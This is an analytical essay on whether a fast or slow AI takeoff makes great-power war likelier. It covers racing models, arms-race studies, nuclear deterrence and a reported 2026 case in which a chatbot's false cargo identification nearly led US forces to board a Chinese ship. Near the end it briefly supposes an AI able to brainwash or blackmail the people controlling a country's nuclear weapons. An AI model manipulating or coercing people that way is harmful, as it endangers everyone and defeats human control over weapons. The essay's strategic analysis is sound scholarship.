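Takeoff speed determines how long governments have to judge each other, but its effect on the length of a crisis is less certain. Missiles are already fast, and even a slow takeoff would eventually give armies AI that reacts in seconds. In a slow takeoff, however, they would have years to test that AI and agree on rules for using it. In a takeoff lasting months, they might rely on it in a crisis before they understood how it behaved. A takeoff lasting a week might be over before they had deployed much of it.

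### The pressure to let AI decide

An obvious way to save time is to let AI make more decisions. If a human commander takes ten minutes to approve a response and a rival's AI can plan and launch an attack in one minute, the commander's side may lose forces while it deliberates. Both governments might prefer to keep humans in charge on both sides, but neither wants to be the only one waiting for a human. Brundage expects competition to make the disadvantage of being more cautious than one's rivals intolerable, although he accepts that slow procurement, risk aversion and a strong preference for human control may delay this shift to AI decisions.

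A government can hand decisions to AI without meaning to. An officer who has to approve 200 targets in a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each, and may do little more than confirm the AI's recommendations. The Decoder describes a case in which the American military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note that one was a school. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran military AI projects, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that military targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Formally keeping a human in charge doesn't guarantee that anyone has the time or skill to disagree with the AI.

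One crisis Brundage warns about is a "flash war", named after the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped cause American share prices to plunge and rebound within minutes. In a flash war, two sides' automated systems, or people who rely too heavily on their advice, respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before any leader understands it. He thinks hotlines may be too slow to stop this unless governments prepare for it, and he sees no public evidence that they have done much. The stock market comparison understates the danger, because nobody can undo a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the crash.

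A government could program its AI to hold fire where a frightened officer might shoot, or let it control only defensive weapons. But a rival couldn't easily check this, and would have to plan for the possibility that the system was more aggressive.

### Cotton-Barratt and Brundage on haste

Cotton-Barratt's distinction between fundamental instability and a failure to navigate fits the game well. As long as striking alone is worth less than 10, there is a peaceful outcome that both sides prefer, and they go to war only if they fail to reach it. Once striking alone is worth more than 10, peace is unstable however well leaders understand the situation.

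Cotton-Barratt thinks rapid change makes two problems more likely. The first, which Patell and Guest also raise, is that a state that got far enough ahead might stop worrying about the penalties for breaking its promises. The second is that leaders might fail to agree on a peaceful arrangement even if one existed. They could hold out for terms they wrongly thought fair, or the only workable settlement might be complicated and unlike anything they had tried before, and they might not come to trust it in time.

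Some of the obstacles he describes have little to do with misunderstanding. A dictator might hope AI would let him rule without anyone's support, and so worry less about an unpopular war. Elected leaders might think the next election would no longer decide their future. In an unsettling period, citizens might become more attached to national pride and refuse to give up any sovereignty to an international body, even if peace required it.

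He thinks failures to navigate are probably easier to prevent than fundamental instability. Governments could study the problem early and agree in advance on how to share both the power and the wealth that AI produces. He would welcome a lasting slowdown in AI progress, but is wary of a temporary pause because progress might be more explosive afterwards, especially if some states continued in secret. A well-timed pause could still help if leaders used it to reach a common understanding. His essay explains how haste could cause a war, but it is weaker evidence of how likely one is, since he is not very confident in any particular estimate of the risk.

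Brundage goes further, arguing that the pace and complexity of change will make international crises likely. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that on that schedule, companies and governments will cut corners on safety to get ahead, and each will assume the worst about how far its rivals have got. As evidence that corner-cutting has begun, he notes that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months.

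He also expects wars that he calls pre-emptive, though most would be preventive in the terms used here. For example, a state might attack if it thought a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The Cold War balance took years to settle, but he says AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, as it regularly does in the private sector.

This comparison is the weakest part of his case. A new model can put one company ahead of another in a week, but it doesn't change any country's submarines or missiles. His argument is stronger if it is about what leaders believe. A government that thought its deterrent was about to fail might act within weeks, even if the military balance had hardly changed.

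### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported, relying on anonymous sources, that a mistake involving AI had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Biddle complained in The Intercept that people were worrying about rogue AI and ignoring a real danger of war (*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, 2026).

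The incident happened in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), which summarises CNN's reporting, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other and circulated within the military.

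Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying.

News reports differ on who made the mistake and who caught it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, and Schuler to the chatbot. Both can be right, since the chatbot gave a wrong answer and the analyst passed it on. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, while Schuler credits officials.

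AI caused the false identification and made it look like ordinary intelligence, but people decided to trust it, and they planned and then called off the boarding. Biddle emphasises that the AI was under direct human supervision. The case supports Brundage's concern about people relying too much on AI advice, but it provides little evidence about weapons that act on their own.

It is harder to judge how close the two countries came to war. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", but nobody has published the intelligence report or the orders. A Pentagon official told the Daily Beast that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports (Ornedo, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026). Three senior senators have demanded investigations into reported military and intelligence AI failures (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military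 AI failures*, 2026).

An earlier mistake suggests that war was far from certain. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The American navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection at a Saudi port found no such chemicals. China was furious, but nobody fought. American intelligence could make this kind of error without AI. In 2026, by contrast, armed men were getting ready to board before anyone had rechecked the evidence.

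Using AI a second time gave the report a professional format but did not add the independent check that the false-alarm example depends on. Better procedures could fix this, but Schuler, citing CNN, writes that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of responsible military AI had filled three of its ten authorised jobs by February 2026. By September, the Pentagon's AI portal had about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). A fast takeoff would probably widen the gap between use and oversight, since officials would have to work out how each new system fails while their colleagues were already using it.

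### Whether AI could help leaders understand faster

AI might also help leaders make up some of the time they lose. It could translate and compare thousands of reports in minutes, flag a warning that contradicts other evidence, or explain how a rival is likely to interpret a planned move. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a faster transition to advanced AI could be more stable, and she expects AI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstanding. Cotton-Barratt suggests that AI could inspect weapons programmes without revealing other secrets, or help governments negotiate.

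Some evidence suggests that AI can monitor armies quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese company, MizarVision, claims to have located American weapons in the Middle East before the 2026 escalation with Iran. The company also claims it can track American medium-range missiles around the Asia-Pacific in real time. It doesn't disclose its data sources, so outsiders can't easily check these claims. Even if they are true, a rival could use the same information either to reassure itself that no attack was coming or to choose targets for its own attack.

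The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research organisation, tested whether AI makes people more aggressive in a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games held in 2023 in which 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, responded to a crisis between two imaginary nuclear powers. Two groups faced the same crisis, except that only one group knew how much AI the rival used. In the first round, the groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference. Most players combined diplomacy with other measures, and the group without the information about AI made more diplomatic approaches.

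This is encouraging, but the experiment was small. With two groups of about 15, a difference on a yes-or-no choice would have to be roughly 36 percentage points to be statistically significant. The experiment also tested the effect of what players knew about a rival's AI, not whether AI advice helped them or what happened when they had less time. Players in both groups wanted to send more surveillance to the region, though some worried that the rival's automated warning system would mistake this for preparation to attack.

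CSIS argues that an AI trained on past crises would seldom predict war, because wars are rare. That may be true of a system built to estimate the chance of war. The chatbot in the ship case was asked a narrower question about cargo, and its wrong answer was alarming enough that aircraft took off. Ornedo quotes one of CNN's sources as saying that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

AI can also make true information harder to recognise. Defense One (2026) reports that Frank Bradley, a leader of American special operations forces, warned in August that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. He said his own staff had experimented with AI, and that an outsider probably couldn't have told their fakes from real material. A leader who receives a video of a missile launch may therefore need longer to decide whether to believe it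 than Kennedy needed with his photographs.

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI advice helps real leaders avoid a war under severe time pressure, and even very good advice would help only if leaders believed it. Two rivals would also both have to trust any AI they used to inspect each other or settle a dispute. Cotton-Barratt expects the risks to rise before such tools are good enough and trusted enough to help. Such trust usually comes from watching a system work for years, which a fast takeoff wouldn't allow.

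## The view that a slow takeoff is more dangerous because near-equals race for years

Brundage and Cotton-Barratt fear that governments would have too little time. A slow takeoff would give them years, but they would spend that time competing with about equally strong rivals. This could be worse than a fast takeoff because it might bring a new crisis every year or two instead of one severe crisis.

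Nobody knows the yearly risk of war during a slow takeoff, but even a small risk adds up over many years. Suppose the takeoff lasts 20 years, and each year a new capability opens a window of vulnerability, a period in which one side can't yet counter the other's new capability. If each window carries a 3 percent chance of war, the chance of at least one war is 46 percent. A fast takeoff with a single window would be equally dangerous only if that window carried a 46 percent chance of war.

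Near-equals are also more prone to the mutual overconfidence that Fearon described. When one side is overwhelmingly strong, both can see roughly how a war would end, but two similar powers can each have good reasons to expect to win. Suppose each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and expects to suffer war damage worth 5. Each then demands at least 55 to keep the peace, but they have only 100 to divide. If each expected damage worth 15 instead, it would settle for 45, and a deal would be possible. The danger is therefore greatest when leaders expect a war to do them little damage.

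A slow takeoff also gives the technology time to spread. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon warns that advanced AI could help small groups and even individuals build biological, chemical and radiological weapons. A government that suffered such an attack might not know whether a rival power was behind it.

### The security dilemma

Two states that both want peace can still frighten each other into an arms race. This is called the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, it makes the other less safe. The other state arms in response, which makes the first less safe.

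Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He thought its severity depended on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and the weapons look alike. It almost disappears when defence is easier and the weapons are easy to tell apart, because a state can then protect itself with weapons that threaten nobody.

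AI does badly on the second of these tests. The same model might find flaws in a country's own networks for engineers to fix, or in a rival's networks for spies to use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI's military and civilian uses are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets.

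An arms race takes time to build up. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of war, described two rivals' military spending with a pair of equations. If the rivals are alike, each changes its yearly spending by

k × (rival's spending) − a × (own spending) + g

Here k is how strongly a country reacts to its rival, a is how much the burden of its own spending holds it back, and g is the amount it adds because of standing grievances. If a is larger than k, spending levels off at g/(a − k). If g is $10 billion, a is 0.5 and k is 0.3, each country ends up spending $50 billion a year. If k is 0.4, each spends $100 billion. If k is 0.6, spending never levels off and eventually grows by about 10 percent a year, doubling about every seven years. Spending would then hardly change during a fast takeoff but would roughly quadruple in a slow one lasting 15 years.

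### Kreps's case for moving faster

Kreps starts from the security dilemma and concludes that ambiguity is more dangerous than speed or power. In her view, the worst period is the one before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. During that period, every government expects something transformative, but none can tell how close its rivals are. The longer this lasts, the more chances governments have to miscalculate.

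Her historical example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AI is harder to judge than nuclear weapons because there are no missiles to count, and the important progress is in data, private code and computing clusters. Companies do much of the most advanced work, and a foreign government can misread a company's schedule as a sign of what that company's government intends.

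Kreps expects AGI to make crises easier to manage once it exists. A government could use it to simulate how its sanctions would hurt its own economy, or how a rival might interpret a naval blockade. Governments and companies could run their own simulators and agree on common ways to test them, since she doesn't think states would accept a single system under the United Nations. If two rivals' forecasts of a move's consequences agreed even partly, their diplomats would have a starting point for talks.

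She makes two large assumptions. She assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, but not each other's designs or data. She also expects full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, with less complete versions arriving sooner. On that schedule, governments could spend a generation guessing. If Brundage was right to expect AI to do almost all computer work by the end of 2027, that period is already short, and a faster takeoff could shorten it only a little.

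Kreps's argument is also about the approach to AGI, whereas takeoff starts at about the point where AGI arrives. It applies to a slow takeoff if rivals still can't judge each other's progress while AI goes far beyond human ability, which seems likely. A faster takeoff would shorten the period in which rivals have to guess, but it wouldn't make their progress easier to see. Governments in a hurry may have more to hide, and the collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely. Kreps accepts that openness is risky for a state whose rival stays secretive. Her reasons support making progress visible at any takeoff speed much more than they support a fast takeoff.

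The early Cold War doesn't clearly support her either. The superpowers avoided war with each other during those 17 years, and it isn't clear that they would have learned the same lessons without the crises if the nuclear arms race had finished sooner.

### A race to skimp on safety

A long race may also have more entrants, who have longer to learn about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how both of these affect the danger. Their model is about accidents and not war. Teams can take risks with their own AI, but they can't attack anyone. Its rules are:

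- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

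A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team also adds the same tiny amount to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it wins. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

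s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. If the teams know everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. It can afford to be careful only when nobody is close behind.

Working through the formulas with µ = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
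|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make disaster more likely everywhere in the table, but they can make it less likely when skill matters much more. With µ = 4, e = 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

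Two later models support the worry about many close rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, companies divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The economist Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the paper, explains in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, a trailing state that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, but a capable and very hostile one may not wait.

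Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model doesn't include takeoff speed. A slow takeoff makes the race it describes more dangerous only if it adds competitors or makes them more hostile. It could also make the race safer, for example by giving researchers time to find precautions that slow development only slightly.

### Whether rivals should know more about each other

The table seems to contradict Kreps, since teams that know nothing are the safest. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close, as near-equals are most likely to, have more reason to cut corners.

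In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to their rivals. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of risk, because a company that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If they learn of a stop only after a long delay, both may race until a disaster happens.

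In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

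Both models are about companies, though the papers suggest they may also apply to the United States and China. They fit a slow takeoff better than a model of a one-time choice does, because rivals would have years to observe and respond to each other. They therefore support Kreps on transparency, but *Racing to Ruin* finds that when companies trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, which can destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped immediately. When they trust each other very little, they race to disaster in every equilibrium.

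### RAND's games of racing and sabotage

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when the race between two countries has this form.

Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. One of them is certain to build AGI first, and it gets A while the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers harm from accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers.

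Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. The table shows what one country can expect.

| What the country and its rival do | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 78 | 58 |
| It stays at the baseline alone | 42 | 22 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 40 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 60 instead of 70. When c is 30, each country prefers the baseline if it expects its rival to choose the baseline too. The threshold between these cases is c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 18 here. Above it, the two countries face a problem like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

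*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly finds that if losing control of AI is nine times as bad as winning is good, building superintelligence alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing control passes 10 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that fear of coming second can make rivals deploy AI early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Which conclusion holds depends on whether a rival responds to restraint by holding back too, which would reduce the danger. If the rival will race regardless, the cautious side faces much the same danger and gives up its chance of winning.

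Root (2026) adds hostile acts in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND. In his first game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. He then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and AI that doesn't do what its makers intended.

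The two RAND papers differ on repeated rounds, which bear directly on whether a long race is dangerous. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help. In their longer game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose these returns are worth 5 a round to each country if both stay at the baseline, 3 if both accelerate, and 8 to a country that accelerates alone. Each promises to stay at the baseline unless the other accelerates, and to accelerate permanently if it does. With c at 10, as in the first column of the table:

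- If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, keeping the promise is worth 115 and breaking it is worth 93.
- If AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving each round, keeping the promise is worth 72 and breaking it is worth 75.

So if each country can tell when the other accelerates, the same promise can hold when AGI is approaching slowly and fail when it is approaching quickly. The papers may differ because a country can respond to acceleration by accelerating too, but may be unable to respond to sabotage or a first strike. A long race is safer if cheating only puts the victim somewhat behind, but more dangerous if it can force the victim out of the race.

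### Whether arms races lead to war

Political scientists have also looked for the danger in historical records by testing whether disputes between states became wars more often when an arms race had come first.

| Author | Disputes | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

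Michael Wallace published the first of these results in 1979. He measured how fast each side's military was growing before a dispute and multiplied the two rates, so the product would be high only if both sides were expanding quickly. Disputes that followed an arms race led to war 82 percent of the time, which suggested that an arms race was a very strong warning sign.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, objected that Wallace's index could mistake one country's build-up for an arms race, and that much of his evidence came from splitting the world wars into many pairs of enemies. When Diehl tried to replicate Wallace's finding with disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, he found a difference small enough to be due to chance.

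Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997). She combined different measures of arms races with different sets of disputes and found a positive, statistically significant link each time. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Her row in the table uses Diehl's measure and shows that disputes led to war about three times as often after an arms race, a much smaller difference than Wallace found. About three quarters of the disputes that followed arms races ended without war.

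Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if bitter rivals were more likely both to arm and to fight. For example, bitter rivals might have 200 disputes, 100 of them after arms races, and milder rivals might have 400, 20 of them after arms races. If bitter rivals went to war in 30 percent of their disputes and milder ones in 5 percent, whether or not they had been arming, war would follow 26 percent of the disputes with an arms race and 10 percent of those without. These rates are close to what Sample found, even though arming has no effect in this example.

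More recently, Nioutsikos wrote that the debate seems stuck. Scholars use long-standing rivalry as a sign that two military build-ups amount to an arms race, but this doesn't explain how rivalry turns build-ups into an arms race.

These studies also can't show whether arming prevents disputes, because they include only states that were already in one. The rates in the table don't separate long races from short ones either. This evidence gives some reason to worry about an AI arms race, but very little reason to think that a 15-year race is worse than a one-year race.

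### One, two or many great powers

A slow takeoff could leave two leading AI powers or half a dozen, and theorists of international politics disagree about which number is safest. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that two is best. In his view, each of two powers knows its main opponent and relies mostly on its own strength, so losing an ally changes little. With several great powers, states depend on allies who might desert them or drag them into a war, as happened in 1914. States might also leave someone else to deal with a threat, as in the 1930s. Waltz thought two powers tend to overreact to each other while several tend to miscalculate, and he considered miscalculation more dangerous.

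Karl Deutsch and David Singer had argued the reverse in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). With two powers, each can give all its attention to the other, and everything one builds is a threat to the other. With six equal powers, each has five rivals and can give each of them only a fifth of its attention. A rival's new weapons are also less alarming because they may be meant for someone else. In Richardson's equation, this makes k smaller. But six powers also form 15 pairs that could quarrel, while two powers form only one.

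A world with a single dominant power isn't necessarily peaceful either. Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. He argued that a dominant power tends to fight weaker states that resist it, and that if it withdraws from a region, the states there may fight each other. But it has no other great power to fight, so such a world may have frequent wars but fewer very large ones.

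History can't settle this argument because the modern world has had only one long period with two dominant powers, and it was also the first with nuclear weapons, so their effects are hard to separate. All these theories were also written for a world in which rankings usually changed over decades. If the United States and China were the only AI powers and took turns leading every few months, each would know who its opponent was, which is the clarity Waltz valued, but would have much more trouble judging its opponent's strength.

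### What governments could do with the extra years

The main reply to this view is that a slow takeoff gives governments time to reduce the risk. In the bargaining model described earlier, a state facing a sudden loss of power would attack, but one in gradual decline may be able to accept compensation each year instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rapid development threatens caution in building AI and society's ability to adapt to it.

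Governments could also use the extra time to build defences. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI progress takes. Their strategy doesn't involve winning the race or slowing it down. But replacing vulnerable equipment and training people to use the new equipment takes years, so such a strategy is more likely to work in a slow takeoff.

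The total risk of war during a slow takeoff can be much lower if governments learn to manage it. A constant 3 percent yearly risk gave a 46 percent chance of war over 20 years. If the yearly risk starts at 3 percent but falls by a fifth each year as governments learn, the chance is only 14 percent. A one-year takeoff with a 20 percent risk would then be more dangerous than the 20-year one.

This reply fails if the lessons governments learn are soon outdated. Rules for drones may be little help once AI can break into the networks that control them. If every five years a new kind of weapon pushes the yearly risk back up to 3 percent, the total risk over 20 years rises to about a third. The reply also fails if smooth technical progress has abrupt military effects. An AI might get slightly better at hacking each month until one more small improvement lets it shut down a rival's air defences.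 A slow takeoff would then include at least one of the sudden shifts in power that make a fast takeoff dangerous, and possibly several.

A slow takeoff also helps only if governments use the extra time to reduce the danger. If each spends it arming, and its rival's buildup spurs it on more than the expense holds it back, the later years could be more dangerous than the early ones. Bargaining may be hardest to begin while both sides still expect to win, since each then sees a settlement as giving up a victory. They may not take bargaining seriously until a crisis frightens them, as happened to the superpowers during the Cold War, and such a crisis could become a war.

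## The view that nuclear weapons prevent great-power war at either speed

In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a well-prepared nuclear state, however far behind in AI, could still destroy some of an attacker's cities. He doubts that a large enough lead in AI would let one great power defeat another, an assumption that people who fear a fast takeoff tend to share with people who fear a slow one. If he is right, neither a six-month lead nor a twenty-year race would make it safe to invade China, Russia or the United States, and takeoff speed matters less than both camps suppose.

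In the bargaining model from the first section, even a state facing a sudden loss of power does not attack if war would do it enough damage, as nuclear retaliation could. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider the threat of retaliation central to explaining why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, make a similar case in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview published by the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours (2026). They expect AI to bring large economic and military advantages, but think a leading AI power still couldn't impose its will on a rival that could retaliate.

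### What a nearly perfect attack would leave

Second-strike capability depends on having some weapons that an enemy can't destroy in time, so states hide their weapons, move them and keep several kinds. The United States, for example, has missiles in silos and on submarines, as well as bombers.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani lists three ways to take away a country's ability to retaliate: destroying its weapons before launch, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and shooting down its missiles in flight. Disabling the networks might not be enough, because some countries have prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions for retaliating if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leadership was killed.

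An attack that destroys almost all of a country's nuclear warheads can still be a disaster for the attacker. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025, updated for 2026) estimate that China has 620 warheads available to its military. If an attack destroyed 95 percent of them, 31 would survive. The table gives the same calculation for other countries.

| | Warheads in military stockpile | Left if 95% are destroyed | Left if 99% are destroyed |
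|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 220 | 44 |
| United States | 3,700 | 185 | 37 |
| China | 620 | 31 | 6 |
| North Korea | 60 | 3 | fewer than 1 |

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers and has deployed perhaps 34. A surprise attack in peacetime might therefore leave China with far fewer usable warheads than the table suggests. But even if only a quarter of the 31 surviving warheads reached their targets, that would be about eight, and each could devastate a city. China would also probably deploy more warheads during a crisis.

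Destroying every weapon is much harder than destroying most of them. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 targets, such as submarines, launchers and storage sites. If it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, and these chances are independent, it has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each target.

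In practice, the chances of success wouldn't be independent, because many of the attacks would rely on the same sensors and software. This makes complete success more likely than calculated, but one hidden flaw could also leave most of the arsenal intact.

### Fearon's argument

Fearon writes that war between great powers before nuclear weapons resembled a wrestling match, in which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Nuclear weapons made it more like an auction, in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and can keep bidding after their armies have lost.

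Suppose a follower values its independence at 80, a leader values taking it away at 20, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The follower would accept up to an 8 percent risk of war, because 8 percent of 1,000 is 80. The leader would accept only 2 percent, so it should back down first even if its economy is ten times as large. Fearon's real-world example is North Korea, which has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion.

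He argues that a leader could escape this situation only with a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that disarmed its rival. He has three main reasons to think AI won't provide either.

An attacker would have to find and destroy many kinds of hidden and moving nuclear weapons at almost the same time, which would require thousands of machines and people to do their jobs correctly. More intelligence doesn't help if the necessary information is missing. An AI can't predict a commander's route, for instance, if the commander chooses it by tossing a coin in private.

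An attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation against the real target. To be 95 percent confident that something fails less than 1 percent of the time, an engineer needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure. A government could only test parts of its plan and simulate the rest. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success, since every simulation depends on assumptions that nobody has been able to check.

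Finally, the defender has cheap countermeasures, many of which don't require advanced AI. It can build decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect important systems from outside networks and develop ways of delivering nuclear weapons that a missile shield wouldn't stop. AI might even make hiding easier. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could improve military deception and so help nuclear deterrence survive.

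Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's weapons, though he doubts that nuclear war would be among the five worst problems if such an AI existed. He also says his argument doesn't depend much on when advanced AI arrives, but that is a different matter from how long takeoff lasts. Decoys and new procedures work only if the defender has time to introduce them, so in a very fast takeoff his third reason is much weaker than the other two.

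Fearon's argument also allows for some wars between nuclear states. India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Fearon considers it very unlikely that one nuclear power could conquer another, but he expects AI to help states seize less important territory. He also thinks nuclear war becomes more likely the more both sides care about what they are disputing.

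### How much damage a leader would accept

Whether destroying 95 percent of an enemy's weapons is good enough depends on how much damage a government would tolerate. Nuclear specialists disagree about this, according to Winter-Levy. Most academics think the surviving 5 or 10 percent would do so much harm that the attacker would gain nothing meaningful. The rival view, called damage limitation, is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so it is worth being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons. Damage limitation has long been the policy of the United States government.

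If the second view is right, a leader could benefit from AI without attacking. Suppose that, in the auction above, better targeting and defences reduced the leader's loss in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 200. The leader would then accept a 10 percent risk of war, compared with the follower's 8 percent, and could win the dispute by threatening to escalate. The follower's arsenal would no longer protect the follower's independence, even though it could still destroy cities.

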